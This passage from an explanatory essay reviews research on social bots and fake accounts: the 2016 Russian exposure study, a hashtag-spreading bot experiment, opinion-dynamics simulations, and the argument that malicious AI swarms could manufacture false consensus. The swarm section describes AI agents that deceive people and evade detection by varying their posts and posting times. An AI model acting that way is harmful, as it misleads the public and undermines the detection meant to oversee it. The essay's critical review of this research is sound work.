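Dunn told Medical Xpress (2020) that he measured exposure because counting only what bots and trolls post can make their content seem more important than it is and give it publicity it wouldn't otherwise get.

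### Russian influence accounts in 2016

Eady and colleagues also examined whether exposure to posts from Internet Research Agency accounts was related to people's opinions and votes. Paid staff did much of the agency's posting, so the results are evidence about fake accounts run largely by people rather than about social bots.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter usernames. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified the Russian posts using lists that Twitter had published.

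About 63% of respondents had at least one potential exposure to a Russian account. The same share of all American Twitter users would be about 32 million people. But 1% of respondents, only 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Based on the article's totals, each of those 15 people had some 30,000 potential exposures in eight months, or well over 100 a day. They probably saw only a fraction of these.

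In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four posts a day from Russian accounts in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none from Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents did.

Most of the exposure came from retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, and by election day these retweets made up 75% to 80% of it. A study that counted only the fake accounts' own followers would therefore have missed most of the audience for their posts.

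Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed their views more during the campaign. They looked at people's ideology, their positions on eight issues (such as a wall on the Mexican border), and how far apart they thought the candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in these views. For voting, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

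These results make a large effect on respondents unlikely but can't exclude a small one. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But they cite field experiments in which issue advertising shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for this study to detect. The upper end of the voting interval, 0.78 points, is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, and he won Michigan by less. The estimates also depend heavily on the few people with very high exposure, most of whom probably supported Trump already. Exposure wasn't random, so other differences between these people and the rest could hide an effect or create a false one.

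The study by Eady and colleagues doesn't cover Facebook, hacking, or the effect of the public argument about Russian interference. They suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

### An experiment with new hashtags

Bots' causal effect on spread is the difference between what spread and what would have spread without them. Nobody can observe the latter, so Shao and colleagues' data on low-credibility articles couldn't show whether bots had amplified those articles. Experiments can provide a comparison, but *Promoting a leader or a cause* says they may be unfeasible or unethical and uses a simulation instead.

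In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using hashtags that were new to Twitter and would presumably not have spread without the bots. They ran 39 bots, which students at the Technical University of Denmark had given invented personalities and locations in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Every day, each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts that seemed likely to follow back, and unfollowed those that hadn't after 24 hours. The bots then targeted people in the Bay Area. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. As a result, many people followed several bots. By November 2014, the bots had about 25,000 followers in total.

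Over the next two and a half weeks, the bots introduced eight hashtags. These included #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #BanksySF, which spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. For each hashtag, every bot posted two tweets based on human-written text. It then retweeted the first four tweets with the hashtag and 15 more from accounts outside the group, and liked every tweet that used it.

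People retweeted the hashtags. The article plots how retweeting varied with exposure but gives no total for how many people took part, so it is better evidence of how exposure affects retweeting than of how much effect the bots had.

The researchers compared two explanations. In simple contagion, every view of a hashtag has the same chance of leading to a retweet. If a person sees each post with probability q, and each view leads to a retweet with probability ρ, then after N posts:

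probability of a retweet = 1 − (1 − ρq)ᴺ

In complex contagion, the chance of a retweet rises steeply once a person has seen the hashtag from enough different accounts. Suppose a person sees one post in five. If one bot posts a hashtag ten times, this person will probably see it, but only from one account. If ten bots post it once each, the person will see it from two accounts on average. The chance of a retweet is higher in the second case under complex contagion, but the same in both cases under simple contagion.

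Complex contagion fitted the data better for every value of q that the researchers tried. However, whether a person saw a hashtag from several bots depended on how many bots they had followed back, rather than on random assignment. People who follow back many strangers may also retweet more readily, which could produce at least part of the pattern even if seeing a hashtag from several accounts has no effect.

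The experiment shows that coordinated bots can start something that people pass on, but not how often bots do so outside the experiment. The hashtags were mostly friendly and harmless, people had supplied the wording, and the bots had spent weeks collecting followers. Bots that promote a disputed political claim would face more resistance, and many of them have far fewer followers. A retweet of #getyourflushot also doesn't show that the person got a flu shot.

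### Models in which a few bots shift opinion

Some researchers have studied bots' effects with agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which simulated people follow simple rules. These models can show what bots could do if real people followed the same rules, but not whether real people follow them.

Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, modelled the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep an opinion to themselves when they sense that others disagree. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, describe the rules. Each simulated person always holds the same one of two opinions, but expresses it only while their confidence exceeds their willingness to censor themselves. At every step, the person's confidence rises or falls according to:

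(neighbours who openly agree − neighbours who openly disagree) / all neighbours who speak

If a person has two neighbours who agree with them and three who disagree, the balance of opinion around them is (2 − 3)/5, or −0.2. If a bot joins the opponents, the balance falls to (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. If one of the two supporters then falls silent, it falls to (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6. One bot can therefore start a chain in which each person who falls silent makes the next more likely to do so.

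In a highly polarised setting, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the network could tip the outcome in two out of three cases, depending on their position and on how densely connected the network was. The bots' effect may be smaller than this suggests. If the two sides start out equal, as they do in Cabrera's version, each should win about half the time without bots, so winning two thirds of the time would be an improvement of about 17 percentage points.

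The result depends on the assumption that people judge what others think from the accounts around them and fall silent when they seem outnumbered. Cabrera and colleagues cite research showing that what people see online only slightly affects their impression of public opinion. They also found that dividing the network into separate communities makes it harder for one side to silence the other across the whole network. In both versions, nobody changes their opinion, only whether they express it.

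*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) models 144 simulated people who each hold three beliefs and can change them. When one person passes on a belief, the chance that the other adopts it equals the share of beliefs they already have in common. The model also has a bot that never changes its beliefs and starts with one that nobody else holds.

The bot's belief spread further when the bot had fewer contacts and sent fewer messages. Suppose Hugo and his friend Gina each hold three beliefs and agree on two. If a busy bot quickly converts Gina to all three of its beliefs, she and Hugo may no longer agree on anything, and he will stop adopting beliefs from her. A quieter bot changes her beliefs more slowly, so she can pass on the bot's belief while she and Hugo still agree on something.

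Changing only the number of contacts had a moderate effect. When a fairly quiet bot's contacts increased from 5% to 95% of the population, the share of people who adopted its belief fell from about 84% to 77%. The effect was larger when activity increased as well. The study's simplest regression predicts a share of about 90% for the least connected and least active bots and 51% for the most connected and most active.

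Even these bots convert about half the population, which shows how much the model differs from Twitter. The simulated people have no news media or other outside sources, and the simulation continues until no belief can change, which favours a bot whose position is fixed. The advantage of weak bots also depends on the assumption that people with nothing in common can't influence each other. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect a largely untested hypothesis.

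Connections can help a bot under different assumptions. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) modelled people who have limited attention and prefer high-quality posts. In this model, bots did the most damage by getting into a large enough part of the network, which mattered more than posting attention-grabbing content.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that coordinated AI agents could have far more influence than earlier bots. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

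They argue that human labour limited the Internet Research Agency, which had to pay people to write posts and could try out only so many ideas. AI agents could find receptive communities, write for each one, test huge numbers of variations and keep whatever got the best response. The agents could also stay active in a community for years. Because their posts and posting times would vary, they would be harder to catch with detectors that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike.

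Schroeder and colleagues expect the main harm to come from false consensus. People take cues from what others seem to think, so many accounts that seem independent could persuade someone whom one account would not. The hashtag experiment offers some support for this, since people were more likely to retweet a hashtag they had seen from several accounts. Ross's model shows how an apparent majority could silence the other side.

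The argument is convincing about cost and detection but less convincing about attention. AI can produce a million posts, but people won't have more time to read them, and other campaigns can use the same tools. The Russian accounts of 2016 were already run by people who could hold a conversation, and their posts mostly reached strong Republicans. If the posts had little effect because these readers already agreed with them, cheaper writing wouldn't change much, though better targeting might. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and mention trends that could reduce them, such as growing scepticism about unverified posts.

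There is still little field evidence from 2025 and 2026. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people provide strategy, local knowledge and established accounts, while AI translates messages and writes many versions of each.

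One state-backed campaign published more articles after it began using AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. This supports the claim that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce without making it less believable, but it doesn't show that more people saw the articles or changed their minds. Simulations such as *IO Factory* (2026), which models an AI-enabled campaign from start to finish, can't show that either.

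The number of bot accounts does not measure how many people see their posts. In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bots, according to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* (Moon, 2026). About 200 of them, or 0.1%, allegedly focused on opposing AI data centres. Those 200 could have reached millions of people or almost nobody.

A study of a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 comes closer to measuring an effect. Dean Jackson interviewed two of its authors, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, for Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). The researchers tracked the campaign's fabricated stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. A search is better evidence of human interest than a reshare by an unknown account, but it doesn't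 show that the person believed the story or first heard it from a bot.

Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian campaigns now try to change what people talk about, and rarely try to change what they believe. Surveys about opinions and votes, like the one Eady and colleagues used, could miss that effect.
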